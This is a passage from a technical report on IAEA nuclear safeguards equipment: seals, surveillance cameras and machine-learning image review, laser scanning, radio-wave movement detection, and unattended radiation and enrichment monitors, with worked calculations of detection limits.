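| Metal cap | None | Vienna | After the seal reaches headquarters | Single use; can stay in place for years | Containers, hatches, equipment cabinets |
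| FVPS | None | On site | Immediate | No maintenance while in place | Same as metal cap |
| COBRA | None | On site | During the visit | No battery to run out | General purpose |
| Ultrasonic bolt | None | On site, mostly under water | During the visit | Decades | Fuel stacks and container lids |
| Adhesive | None | On site | During the visit | 24 hours or less | Temporary closure |
| EOSS | Battery or external supply | On site or remotely | During the visit, or sooner by remote reading | About two years per set of main batteries | Enclosures that staff open periodically |

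In 2009 the IAEA checked 19,662 seals after removal and 8,532 in place. In 2021 it checked 27,900 altogether, nearly the same total, and over 17,000 of these were passive seals. On these figures, a seal that inspectors can check on site could relieve headquarters of well over half of the agency's seal examinations.

With so many seals, the records matter as much as the hardware. Staff use the number on a seal to find its reference image, then compare the random patterns to check that the seal is genuine. If an inspector writes down the wrong number or takes a blurred photograph, even a good seal may be useless as evidence on the next visit. The FVPS reader keeps records automatically, which should reduce such mistakes.

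An inspectorate also has to keep count of its unused seals and control access to the reference images. A stolen blank saves a forger the trouble of making one, although it matches no reference image until somebody adds the right marks. Theft of a seal that staff have already marked and registered is more dangerous, because the thief could study the marks and prepare a copy before an inspector attached the original. Anyone who could replace the reference image could make even a crude forgery pass.

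The longer a seal stays in place, the longer an opponent has to plan an attack on it, so White and colleagues recommend replacing seals periodically. They apply the same argument to whole designs, since an opponent who finds a weakness can exploit it for as long as the design is in use. Opponents have had half a century to study the metal cap. But every replacement requires another visit to the container, and a bolt in a fuel pool may be so hard to reach that a life of decades is an advantage.

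Replacing seals also exposes inspectors to radiation. Suppose the dose rate beside each of 100 containers is 0.1 millisieverts an hour and an inspector needs three minutes to cut off a seal and attach a new one. The work takes five hours, and the inspector receives 0.5 millisieverts. If the inspector can instead check each seal in place with a reading device in one minute, the dose falls to about 0.17 millisieverts. Reading electronic seals remotely avoids that exposure until the batteries need changing. Seals returned from the field may be contaminated, so a laboratory at the agency's headquarters monitors them for radiation.

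## Surveillance cameras and the review of their images

At the plutonium store, inspectors can seal the roof hatch but depend on a camera at the door. A safeguards camera is installed in a building run by the party under inspection, and inspectors may not see its images for months. An ordinary security camera, by contrast, belongs to the building's owner, whose guards watch the images live or check them after a break-in.

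The camera takes still pictures at set intervals instead of continuous video. In the IAEA's 2016 article on its monitoring equipment, Gabor Hadfi, the head of the surveillance team, says that stills save battery power and are easier to process and analyse. The camera keeps a copy of its images in its housing even when it sends them elsewhere, so cutting the cable does not destroy them. It also signs each image cryptographically so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has altered it.

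Surveillance cameras have to work unattended. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, one portable model could run for up to 100 days on batteries, slightly longer than the three-month timeliness goal for spent fuel. A system for up to six cameras could run for about 48 hours after a power cut. The agency connected hard-to-reach cameras by cable to recording units in safer places, so that inspectors did not have to enter a radiation area. Underwater cameras for reading the numbers on fuel bundles had to withstand very high radiation at a depth of 15 metres.

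The agency repeatedly looked for a commercial product that could do all this. Even the products that came close needed modifications that would have added significant cost.

### How often to take a picture

Inspectors need two images of a removal to see its direction, and this sets an upper limit on the interval between pictures. Let *T* be the time for which the item is in view during the fastest possible removal, and *d* the interval between pictures. In the worst case, the removal starts just after a picture. The next pictures come after *d*, 2*d*, 3*d* and so on. For the second to fall within the removal, 2*d* must be no more than *T*, so

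*d* ≤ *T*/2

Planners should assume the worst case, since an operator who works out the timing can choose that moment to start.

Suppose the fastest removal from a store takes 12 minutes and four cameras cover the building. The interval can be six minutes at most.

| Interval | Images certain to show a 12-minute removal | Images per camera per day | Images from four cameras in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
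| 1 second | 720 | 86,400 | 31,104,000 |
| 1 minute | 12 | 1,440 | 518,400 |
| 4 minutes | 3 | 360 | 129,600 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 288 | 103,680 |
| 6 minutes | 2 | 240 | 86,400 |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 144 | 51,840 |
| 15 minutes | 0 | 96 | 34,560 |

A six-minute interval between pictures leaves no margin if the crane is faster than planners thought. With a five-minute interval, the camera would still take two pictures of a removal that lasted only ten minutes. If the removal took as long as planned, a four-minute interval would mean inspectors could lose one picture and still have two.

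The agency's cameras take images at intervals ranging from one second to ten minutes or more. The intervals are longer in storage facilities, where moving material requires a crane and so takes time, and shorter in enrichment plants.

At one picture every five minutes, each camera takes 25,920 pictures in 90 days. An inspector who spent one second on each of the 103,680 pictures from all four cameras would need almost 29 hours. Playing the four sequences side by side would reduce this to about seven hours, but the inspector would have to watch four pictures at once. A 12-minute removal would appear in two or three images from each camera that covered it.

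The IAEA maintained over 1,300 surveillance cameras in 2021. If each took a picture every five minutes, they would produce about 137 million pictures a year. Viewing each for one second would take 38,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 20 people. Actual intervals vary, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. This volume explains why the agency has put so much effort into software that selects the images worth reviewing.

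### Coverage, light and triggers

A camera's field of view must cover the whole area of interest. The agency puts cameras in storage areas, in and near spent fuel ponds, and at transit points that material can pass through. A fisheye lens covers more than 180 degrees, and one of the newer cameras can record up to four fields of view at once. Both reduce the number of cameras needed, but a single fault or obstruction then removes more of the record.

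Surveillance needs backup lighting because, if the lamps in the store fail, the cameras keep taking authentic images that show nothing. The agency therefore developed a battery-powered LED light that works in air and under water and has no bulbs to replace.

A camera can also take a picture in response to an event. Many cameras compare successive images and respond when the scene changes, while others respond to a separate sensor. At one fuel fabrication plant, a camera takes a picture when a neutron counter's reading rises above a set level, which lets inspectors identify the sample being measured. An electronic seal on the store's roof hatch could trigger the crane camera whenever someone opened the hatch. In 2011 the agency was evaluating a sensor that would trigger pictures if someone broke through a wall.

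Triggers capture fast events without filling the memory, but they work best alongside pictures taken at regular intervals. If a camera took only triggered pictures, a reviewer who found none for a month could not tell whether nothing had happened or the trigger had failed.

Digital signatures do not prevent someone from placing a photograph of the undisturbed store in front of the lens, and the camera would sign its image of the photograph as usual. The 2011 handbook lists a laser range finder, then under development, to counter tampering in front of the lens. It would measure a shorter distance to a photograph held a few centimetres away than to the store itself.

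### From film to the current cameras

Surveillance cameras first recorded on film, then on videotape, and later digitally. Digital cameras are more reliable because they have fewer moving parts, with no film or tape to move through the machine. Digital images are also easier to encrypt, send and search.

For many years the DCM-14 was the standard, a compact digital module that the agency connected to an ordinary video camera. The module digitised, compressed, signed, encrypted and stored the pictures, and detected changes in the scene. It also managed the power supply during a power cut. Because the module was common to all its systems, the agency could assemble five basic types, from a single self-contained camera to a network of 16. A self-contained camera with a 2-gigabyte card could hold up to 150,000 images of about 13 kilobytes each. The card would last more than 500 days at one picture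 every five minutes, but less than two days at one picture a second.

The Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS) replaced the earlier system. It takes high-resolution colour pictures as often as once a second, uses little power and works with any number of cameras. A sealed core inside each camera protects the sensitive electronics and data, so third parties can replace the parts around it without putting the authenticity of the images in doubt. Technicians can also swap a faulty module on site.

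The changeover took longer than the agency planned in 2011, when it expected to start in 2012 and finish by about 2020. *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014), a symposium poster, says the system had reached the field after more than five years of development. In its report on the year to June 2025, the IAEA wrote that it had "almost completed" the move to cameras based on two newer modules, the DCM-C5, which belongs to the NGSS, and the DCM-A1. Nearly all the agency's cameras in 2026 are therefore probably of the new types, with perhaps a few DCM-14 systems left.

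### When the images do not settle the matter

A surveillance record becomes inconclusive if the lights fail, something blocks the view, the camera breaks down or pictures are missing. How serious a gap is depends on its length compared with the removal time.

Losing 20 isolated pictures out of a camera's 25,920 can do less harm than losing two consecutive ones. Each isolated loss leaves ten minutes between the pictures on either side, so a 12-minute removal would still appear in at least one image, though inspectors might not be able to tell which way the item moved. Two consecutive losses leave a 15-minute gap, and the whole removal could fit inside it.

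Review software can count missing pictures and find black ones. *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection*, a conference paper on the agency's review software, describes both functions but calls their capabilities "not optimum". A view blocked by a stack of crates is probably harder to detect automatically, because the picture is neither missing nor black. When this happens, inspectors have to decide whether a container could have passed behind the crates, and whether another camera or a seal covers the same route.

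Cameras cannot show what a cask holds or detect radiation, so the agency often analyses their images together with data from radiation monitors. The monitors register a rise in radiation, and the images show what caused it.

### Software for reviewing images

For more than two decades, inspectors reviewed images with the General Advanced Review Software (GARS). It decrypted the pictures, checked that they were authentic and marked those in which the scene had changed. GARS became difficult to maintain, and *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) presents its successor. NGSR plays synchronised sequences from old and new cameras, so an inspector can follow a cask from one area to the next. It also detects motion better and lets inspectors save a half-finished review. Inspectors who tested it expected it to reduce review time significantly.

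Motion detection marks any image in which part of the picture has changed, whether the cause is a worker walking past the door or a container on its way out. On a busy site, most of the marked images show ordinary work, but the inspector still has to look at all of them.

Machine learning can mark only the objects and activities that matter for safeguards. The agency's developers concentrated on spent fuel casks moving from ponds to dry storage at power plants with CANDU reactors, because those reviews took inspectors especially long. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes how dedicated servers automatically search images when they arrive from a remote camera. NGSR then marks the events the servers find and fills in a draft report with a list of predefined activities. The inspector examines each event and decides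 what it means.

### Training data

Image recognition models usually learn from many pictures with the objects labelled, but such pictures are scarce in safeguards. Spent fuel casks rarely appear in public image collections, the objects vary between facilities, and inspectorates cannot send confidential images to an outside company for labelling. Because so little real material was available, Sandia introduced a public set of real and synthetic pictures of uranium hexafluoride containers in 2023, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards*.

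The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tried several ways around the shortage. *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review* (Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira, 2022) combined synthetic images with a small number of real ones, but tested this only in a laboratory. *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, 2023) proposed that inspectors train the models themselves while reviewing images.

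*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes the Next Generation Model Trainer, which came from that idea. The software trains a separate model for each camera and area of interest. A large model that has already learned general visual features turns each picture into a set of numbers, and a small classifier learns to give a yes or no answer from them. To reduce labelling, the software selects the pictures from which the classifier is likely to learn most for the inspector to label, and copies those labels to similar pictures.

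Using a separate model for each camera makes the task easier because the background hardly changes. But one model's good results at one door are weak evidence of how another model will perform at the next, so inspectors have to validate each model separately.

### How accurate are the models?

The clearest published figure comes from early work by the agency and two US laboratories, Brookhaven and Sandia. Their deep learning model found spent fuel casks in a set of 475 images with a mean average precision of 92.9% (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity*). The model was trained on roughly 1,900 other images, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*, and models trained on fewer images did nearly as well.

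The model's score combines precision, the share of its detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real casks that it finds, so it does not show that the model missed 7.1% of the casks. Users can adjust the model to favour precision or recall. In a set of images with 100 casks, a strict setting might mark 80 objects, all of them casks, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 80%. A looser setting might find 98 of the casks but also mark 50 other objects, for a precision of 66% and a recall of 98%. Mean average precision summarises performance across all such settings. Recall matters more for safeguards, because a false alarm takes an inspector a minute to check, while a missed cask could be a diversion.

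A model that misses a cask in one picture may still detect its movement, because the cask should appear in at least two. If the model missed 10% of casks and its errors were independent, it would miss the cask in both of two pictures 1% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since poor light or a tarpaulin would affect both pictures.

Thomas and colleagues report that the later CANDU system's accuracy is "far superior" to that of motion detection. This is encouraging, but motion detection is a low standard for deciding which changes matter.

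The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the centre's model trainer reduced the number of events inspectors had to review in a six-month period from 700 to 11, or by 98%. The announcement, which comes from the tool's developer, says the tool is "still spotting everything that matters", but gives no miss rate or number of test events.

### Does the IAEA use machine learning routinely?

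The IAEA uses deep learning to review surveillance images, but at few sites. By June 2025 it had authorised the technique for routine inspection use at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency had cameras at 170 sites in 2011, so most of its image review probably still relies on motion detection and inspectors checking images by eye. It plans to add the European model trainer to NGSR. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, was already introducing the trainer at installations across the EU in May 2026.

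The case for using these models is strong. An inspector who looks through 100,000 nearly identical pictures will miss things too, and *Using Deep Machine Learning* describes visual review as slow and error-prone. Wolfart and colleagues add that a growing number of facilities need their images analysed almost in real time, which is difficult with existing methods. If review took less time, the agency could also set cameras to take pictures more often.

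The model's training pictures show declared casks on normal routes, so they may not include the kind of diversion inspectors most need to find. A diverter might use a different container, cover it with a sheet or take it out in pieces. Motion detection would still mark the change, because it does not depend on what the object looks like. A model trained to find casks might discard the picture, and the inspector might never look at it.

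Testing reduces this risk only slowly. If a model finds all of *n* known events, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Inspectors would need about 300 events without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%. If the 11 events in the Joint Research Centre's example were all real and came from one camera, collecting 300 would take nearly 14 years. The result would still apply only to events like those tested.

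Inspectors could also look at a random sample of the pictures that the model rejects. This would reveal a model that often fails, but it is a poor way to find a single removal. If the removal appears in two of the rejected pictures and inspectors check 5% of all the rejected ones, the chance of seeing at least one of the two is just under 10%.

General-purpose models may help with unfamiliar objects. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes tools from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that can search images from a written prompt. An inspector could in principle search for "a covered load on a trolley" without training a model on covered loads. The researchers tried the tools during a training exercise, processing the images overnight and presenting the results on the last day. The participants liked the text prompts, but this does not show that the tools would find a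 concealed removal. A better test would stage removals in front of the cameras, with covered loads and unfamiliar containers, and count how many the software marks.

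## Laser mapping and 3D scanning of containers, items and rooms

An intact seal on a container in the plutonium store shows that nobody has opened the lid. But a diverter could cut through the side instead, take out the plutonium, weld the piece back in and grind the joint smooth. An inspector might miss the repair, especially under fresh paint. A laser scan can reveal it because the repaired metal differs slightly in shape from an earlier scan.

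Inspectors can apply the same comparison to other objects. The surface of a steel cylinder is irregular enough to identify it, and a scan of a whole room can reveal a pipe added since the last visit. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) developed the main systems for all three tasks.

### Measuring shape with a laser

At short range, scanners can use triangulation. A laser projects a line onto the surface and a camera views it from the side, so the line appears displaced wherever the surface is higher. If the angle between the beam and the camera's line of sight is θ, a bump of height *h* displaces the line by *h* sin θ. At 30°, a bump 50 micrometres high, about half the thickness of a sheet of paper, moves the line by 25 micrometres, which a camera can resolve only from close up.

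Over longer distances, scanners can time a pulse of light instead. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so a difference of 3 cm changes the travel time by 0.2 billionths of a second. To detect the 50-micrometre bump, the scanner would have to time the pulse 600 times more precisely.

Finer detail also means more data, since scanning an area *A* with points spaced *s* apart takes roughly *A*/*s*² points. The table assumes a container 1 m across and 2 m high with a weld 10 mm wide around its lid, and a room measuring 20 by 10 by 5 m.

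| Surface | Distance from scanner | Area | Point spacing | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the container | Under 1 m | 6.3 m² | 0.5 mm | 25 million |
| Weld around the lid | Under 1 m | 0.031 m² | 0.05 mm | 13 million |
| Side of the container, at weld resolution | Under 1 m | 6.3 m² | 0.05 mm | 2.5 billion |
| Walls, floor and ceiling of the room | Up to 11 m | 700 m² | 5 mm | 28 million |
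| The same room, at container resolution | Up to 11 m | 700 m² | 0.5 mm | 2.8 billion |

The two finer spacings come from Busboom, Sequeira and colleagues (2007), who designed a method for flasks that carry mixed uranium-plutonium fuel. They scanned welds more finely to capture the ripples that molten metal leaves as it sets. In a room, the spacing also depends on distance, because the scanner turns by a fixed angle between points. A setting that puts points 5 mm apart at 11 m puts them 45 mm apart at 100 m.

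### Containers and their welds

The JRC's laser mapping system for containment verification (LMCV) needs a reference scan from a time when inspectors trusted the container, such as the day they sealed it. In the method for fuel flasks, the software joins many scans into one model of the whole surface. On later visits, the inspector scans random parts of the surface and welds, and the software compares these scans with the model.

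The inspector sets up the scanner by hand and cannot return it to exactly the same position, so the software must first align the scans. For the body of the container, it uses the cylindrical shape of the surface. For a weld, it corrects for the imperfect alignment and then reduces the weld to a few curves, such as its width and height along its length, according to *Containment Verification Using 3D Laser Technology* (2007). It can match these curves to any stretch of the reference, so the inspector can start anywhere on the weld.

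In *Container weld identification using portable laser scanners*, Taddei, Boström and colleagues (2015) scored each match by cross-correlation, which in its usual normalised form is close to 1 when two curves rise and fall together and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The threshold must lie between the scores for repeat scans of one weld and those for different welds. In tests on hundreds of welds, the system produced no false positives or false negatives. This is good evidence that it can tell ordinary welds apart, but weaker evidence that it can detect deliberate copies, which the developers assume nobody can make.

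Busboom and colleagues tested whether scans could reveal tampering. They cut a weld and rewelded it, and cut a hole in a surface, welded the piece back and ground the joint smooth. The scans revealed both changes, but the tests were too few to give a detection rate. *Container integrity verification using laser triangulation* (Busboom and Sequeira, 2007) found that the scanner's measurement error was larger than the errors from calibration and alignment, so a better scanner should detect smaller changes.

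Scanning only part of a container works better for the lid than for the sides. To remove a welded lid, a diverter has to cut the weld all the way round, so scanning even a short stretch of it should reveal the damage. A diverter could cut and repair a hole anywhere in the side, so inspectors who scan a random quarter of the surface have only about a one in four chance of covering a small repair.

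The proposal to the IAEA was to map the closure welds with a laser, which was simpler than X-raying them. Engineers had considered a radiography system, but Refalo, of the Westinghouse Savannah River Company in the United States, reports that it proved too expensive, partly because the facility would have needed two.

The agency's 2011 handbook lists LMCV as already implemented. It describes the measurement as interferometry, which compares light waves, whereas the JRC's papers describe triangulation. The IAEA (2016) called LMCV the newest seal technology in use. It is unclear how many containers inspectors check this way in 2026.

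### Recognising uranium cylinders

Enrichment plants receive and ship uranium hexafluoride (UF6) in large steel cylinders. A full cylinder of low-enriched uranium can hold close to a significant quantity. An operator could divert a cylinder or secretly enrich material from an undeclared one. The serial number painted on a cylinder is easy to copy.

The laser item identification system (L2IS) recognises each cylinder by the fine irregularities of its surface. Inspectors use a portable scanner to record the cylinders the plant intends to feed into the process over the coming months. A fixed scanner then monitors the route between process areas with no inspector present. It scans the front of each passing cylinder and compares it with the recorded surfaces. A cylinder with no match may be undeclared.

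A false match becomes more likely as the list of references grows. Suppose two different cylinders match by mistake once in 10,000 comparisons. An undeclared cylinder compared with 500 references would then have about a 5% chance of passing as one of them. If the error rate were one in a million, that chance would be about 0.05%.

Ruggeri, Boström and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic laser-based identification for UF6 cylinders*, evaluated the laser identification system on several years of data, including a full year of tests at a working facility. *Laser based Monitoring of UF6 cylinders* lists the difficulties of finding a scanner location that suits every type of cylinder, detecting non-standard containers and relying on the operator as little as possible.

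L2IS identifies each passing cylinder but not its contents. The IAEA therefore suggests using it to track cylinders selected for measurement until inspectors can measure them. The 2011 handbook describes this system, too, as implemented, but that is weak evidence about its use fifteen years later.

### Finding changes in a room

Inspectors also have to check that a facility is built and arranged as the state declared, a task the IAEA calls design information verification. A new pipe between two tanks could be part of a diversion path, but it is hard to spot among hundreds of others. Inspectors traditionally compared blueprints with what they could see.

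The JRC's 3D laser range finder, first prototyped in 2002, automates the comparison. Jung, Lebrun and colleagues describe the steps in *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*. Inspectors scan the room from several positions, because one object can hide another, and the software combines the scans into a reference model. They check this model against the operator's drawings, because otherwise any undeclared pipe in the first scan would be recorded as normal. On later visits they scan the room again, and the software calculates how far each surface has moved, colours the changes and records their coordinates. The second scan can be taken from different positions or with a different scanner.

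The inspector sets the smallest movement that counts as a change. *Change detection and deformation analysis using static and mobile laser scanning* explains why this must allow for more than the error of one scan: the errors in both scans add up. If each has an independent error of 1 mm (one standard deviation), the difference between them has an error of

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 mm

A threshold of three standard deviations is therefore about 4.2 mm. If errors are normally distributed, 0.27% of points in an unchanged room would exceed it, or about 76,000 of the 28 million in the table. Most would be scattered, whereas a new pipe 5 cm wide and 1 m long would cover about 2,000 neighbouring points, so software can remove most of the false alarms by ignoring isolated points.

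Poor alignment causes a different pattern of false changes. If the software rotates the new scan 0.02° too far, a wall 11 m away appears to move by nearly 4 mm. Raising the threshold hides such errors, but also hides small real changes. Inspectors should keep comparing new scans with the original reference, because if each scan became the reference for the next, an operator could move a partition in steps too small to trigger the threshold.

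Jung and colleagues report that the system can capture a scene to within millimetres in a few minutes, and that inspectors used it at a Japanese facility. A laser scan shows only surfaces, but ground-penetrating radar can find a metal box under a floor. The radar reaches up to 15 m into dry concrete or rock but sometimes less than 1 m into wet clay. An X-ray fluorescence device can identify most alloys in seconds, which helps inspectors work out what a new pipe is for. *Combining Measurements with Three-Dimensional Laser Scanning System and Coded Aperture Gamma-Ray Imaging* describes adding a gamma-ray camera to establish whether the pipe holds, or has held, nuclear material.

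The equipment's cost and bulk limited its early use. *New Tools for Facility Change Detection through 3D-Sensing for IAEA Safeguards* (Hall and Duchene, 2015) reports that inspectors were using the range finder only in limited circumstances. Smaller equipment has since made scanning easier. The JRC built a backpack scanner which, according to LIDAR Magazine, records where in the facility the inspector made each observation.

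The strongest evidence of laser scanning in current use comes from Onkalo, Finland's underground repository for spent fuel, where inspectors have scanned the tunnels since 2014. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) reports that precise static scanners provide the reference model, and faster mobile scanners check the tunnels for changes against it.

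### Paint, rust and confidential equipment

Corrosion recorded in the reference scan helps to identify a container, but new corrosion makes later scans differ from the reference. A coat of paint is often 50 micrometres thick or more, enough to fill the fine marks on a weld. A cylinder's fingerprint may not survive sandblasting and repainting, although the developers of L2IS state that it survives extreme environmental conditions. Inspectors would therefore have to check the container before such work and take a new reference scan afterwards. Otherwise, a diverter could use routine maintenance to explain a failed match.

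The harder problem in scanning a room is that objects block the scanner's view. If a tank hides the same part of a wall in both scans, the software will not detect any change the operator has made there. Inspectors can scan from more positions, but only where the operator allows them to go.

A complete scan can also record sensitive information. A model of an enrichment plant accurate to a millimetre would show the shape and layout of equipment, which the operator has commercial reasons to hide and which would help another country build a plant. One solution is to measure less, as with L2IS, which needs to scan only the cylinders moving between process areas. According to AZoOptics' *Laser-Based Item Monitoring System Offers Alternative to Video Surveillance*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States developed a laser system that monitors items without video, for places where cameras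 might reveal proprietary information.

### A laser curtain

Periodic scans show that something has changed, but not when. *Laser Curtain for Containment and Tracking* (Sequeira, Wolfart and colleagues, 2021) describes fixed scanners that map a store 5 to 20 times a second. The software divides the store into zones, which can be as small as the parking place of one spent fuel cask. When a large enough object enters a zone, the software records the time and place and can trigger a camera. Inspectors compare the sequence of events with the movements that the operator declared.

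The curtain works in the dark because the lasers supply their own light. Each scanner has a range of up to 200 m, is accurate to 3 cm, and spreads 32 laser lines over a vertical angle of 40°. If the lines were evenly spaced, they would be about 45 cm apart at 20 m, which is close enough to follow a cask or a crane but much too far apart to find a repaired hole. The curtain therefore cannot replace close-up scans of the containers.

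In 2021, the developers were preparing a trial at a store in Gundremmingen, Germany. Operational use was planned there and in Belgium, Finland and Slovakia.

### Detecting movement with radio waves

Some places, such as bunkers that store nuclear warheads, are too secret for cameras or regular visits. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed for such a bunker, which detects movement in a closed room by measuring how radio waves bounce around inside.

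The researchers tested the method in a steel container about 6 m long, holding empty steel drums. One antenna sends signals at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz, and a second measures how strongly each arrives. The result depends on the position of everything in the container. To prevent the host from recording one measurement and replaying it for years, the researchers added 20 small aluminium mirrors, each on a motor with 200 positions, so that every combination of angles produces a different response.

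Before leaving, the inspector measures the responses to a secret list of random combinations of mirror settings. Later, the inspector sends one of these combinations remotely, and the host must set the mirrors to match and return the response within a short time. The inspector uses each combination once and can mix in random decoys so that the room is under almost constant observation. Each measurement takes about 0.4 seconds, so preparing enough combinations for one real check every hour for a year would take just under an hour.

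The same combination never gives exactly the same response twice because of noise and changes in temperature and humidity. The researchers measured this variation over four weeks and set the threshold at three standard deviations above its mean. Moving one drum by about 1 mm produced a change above the threshold. Moving it by 7.5 mm changed the response as much as removing it altogether, so an inspector could not tell what had happened from the size of the change and would still have to go and look.

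To cheat, a host would have to predict the right responses after disturbing the room. The system's security does not depend on a tamper-proof sensor or secret keys in the equipment. The researchers estimate that 20 mirrors give at least 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, distinguishable combinations, which would take some 15 billion years to measure.

A neural network could learn to predict the system's responses from only a sample of them. The best network trained on about a million responses could not predict new ones well enough to pass with 16 to 20 mirrors. But the researchers extrapolate that about 11 million responses, which a host could collect in roughly eight weeks, would be enough to defeat the 20-mirror system. This is a serious weakness for a store that has to stay closed for years. More mirrors would help, because the amount of data needed rises steeply with their number. A power law through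 the estimates for 16 and 20 mirrors suggests that about 42 would be needed to withstand ten years of continuous measurement. That extrapolates well beyond the experiment, and a better model could need less data.

The prototype was also indoors, and four weeks of stable measurements are weak evidence that it would stay stable in a bunker over several winters. The method suits only rooms that nobody needs to enter. If staff go in to repair a lamp and nudge a drum, the room's responses no longer match the old ones, and the inspector has to return, verify the contents and start a new list.

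## Unattended monitors and remote data transmission

An unattended monitoring system is a set of sensors that measures and records by itself for long periods. For example, a neutron counter at the door of a plutonium store can take readings on any day of the year with no inspector in the building. Remote data transmission sends the readings to the inspectorate, so nobody has to visit to collect them.

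One such system, for canisters of plutonium powder, automates much of an inspector's work. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, the inspector gives the operator an electronic list of canisters to verify. Plant staff move them through a neutron counter during their normal shifts, and neutrons from each canister trigger a camera that records its number. The inspector doesn't have to be present for the measurements, but still collects and judges the results. An improved version measures the plutonium with an uncertainty below 0.85%, or less than 85 g in a 10 kg canister, so inspectors need to send fewer samples to a laboratory.

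### The fuel path of a CANDU reactor

Most power reactors shut down for refuelling, which can take weeks and happens in view of the agency's cameras. A CANDU reactor refuels while it is running. Its fuel bundles, each about half a metre long, lie in several hundred horizontal channels. One machine pushes fresh bundles into one end of a channel, and another receives the irradiated ones at the far end. This happens several times a day, in an area too radioactive to enter. Because refuelling doesn't require a shutdown, an operator could remove fuel after a short time in the core, when its plutonium is better suited to weapons.

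Whitlock (2025), in *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design*, explains that inspectors cannot reach a CANDU reactor's fuel until it arrives in the spent fuel pool. From the late 1970s, engineers therefore worked with Canadian support to develop monitors, which became part of the standard plant design. A typical CANDU reactor has around 20 sensors.

Core discharge monitors measure neutrons and gamma rays near the face of the reactor to detect irradiated fuel as it comes out. They work whether the reactor is running or shut down. Because the background signal rises in proportion to the reactor's power, the same record also shows the power level.

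Further along the route, a bundle counter uses gamma detectors with shielding that limits each one to a narrow slice of the path. If detector A responds before detector B, the fuel is moving towards the pool. If B responds first, it is coming back. Bundles normally travel in pairs, so the counter also has to distinguish one bundle from two. The method varies between plants, but the principle is simple. If the detectors are a distance *d* apart and B responds a time *t* after A, the speed is *d*/*t*. If A's signal lasts for a time *s*, the length of the passing fuel is roughly

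length = (*d*/*t*) × *s*

Suppose the detectors are 1 m apart, the delay is 10 seconds and the signal lasts 10 seconds. The fuel is then 1 m long, or two bundles. If the machine runs at half the speed, both times double and the calculated length stays the same.

Other detectors, known as yes/no monitors, cover access ports that are not part of the normal route. They register only whether irradiated fuel has gone through. Inspectors compare all three records with the operator's declaration. The table assumes that the operator declared the discharge of eight bundles at 10:00, except where noted.

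| Core discharge monitor | Bundle counter | Yes/no monitors | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge at 10:00 | Four pairs towards the pool | No signal | The declaration is correct |
| Discharge at 10:00 | Three pairs towards the pool | No signal | Two bundles are still on the way, or a detector has failed |
| Discharge at 10:00 | Three pairs towards the pool | Signal | Two bundles may have left through a port |
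| Discharge that the operator did not declare | Four pairs towards the pool | No signal | The operator's records are wrong, or it refuelled secretly |
| No discharge | One pair away from the pool | No signal | Fuel has come back out of the pool |

A missing pair of bundles contains little plutonium. If each bundle holds 75 g, a plausible figure, a significant quantity is 107 bundles. But a diverter who took one pair a day would have that many in 54 days, well within the three-month timeliness goal for spent fuel. The counter therefore has to count individual bundles correctly every day.

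The monitors show how many strongly radioactive objects moved, in which direction and when. They cannot read a bundle's serial number or measure its plutonium accurately. Inspectors use an underwater camera in the pool to identify bundles.

### Heat instead of radiation

At research reactors, radiation is a less dependable guide because operators can rearrange the core, which changes the radiation level. The agency can measure the heat instead. The reactor's thermal power is

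*P* = *m* × *c* × Δ*T*

where *m* is the mass of cooling water flowing per second, *c* the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree (4.18 kJ) and Δ*T* the rise in temperature across the core. If 100 kg of water a second warms by 5 °C, the power is about 2.1 megawatts. If the operator had declared one megawatt, inspectors would want to know why, because a reactor that runs at higher power can make more plutonium.

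### Enrichment monitors on gas pipes

A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel at 5% enrichment could, with changes to its piping or operation, make highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can fix a gamma detector to the pipe that carries the enriched gas, uranium hexafluoride, out of the centrifuges. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts, and their rate *C* depends on how many uranium-235 atoms are in front of the detector. That number rises with the enrichment *E*, but also with the pressure *p* of the gas, and it falls as the temperature *T* rises and the gas thins out:

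*C* = *k* × *E* × *p*/*T*, so *E* = *C* × *T*/(*k* × *p*)

Here *k* is a constant that depends on the pipe and the detector. Suppose the detector counts 1,000 gamma rays a minute at 4% enrichment, and the count later rises to 1,500. The enrichment is still 4% if the pressure has also risen by half, but it is 6% if the pressure and temperature have not changed. A gamma detector is therefore of little use here without separate measurements of the gas pressure and temperature.

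The continuous enrichment monitor (CEMO) measures gas pressure by passing X-rays from a cadmium-109 source through the pipe, since denser gas absorbs more of them. Its output is either go or no-go. It reports its working condition twice a day and sends an alarm if it cannot confirm that the uranium is low-enriched or if it develops a fault. The source loses half its strength in about 15 months, so it needs periodic replacement.

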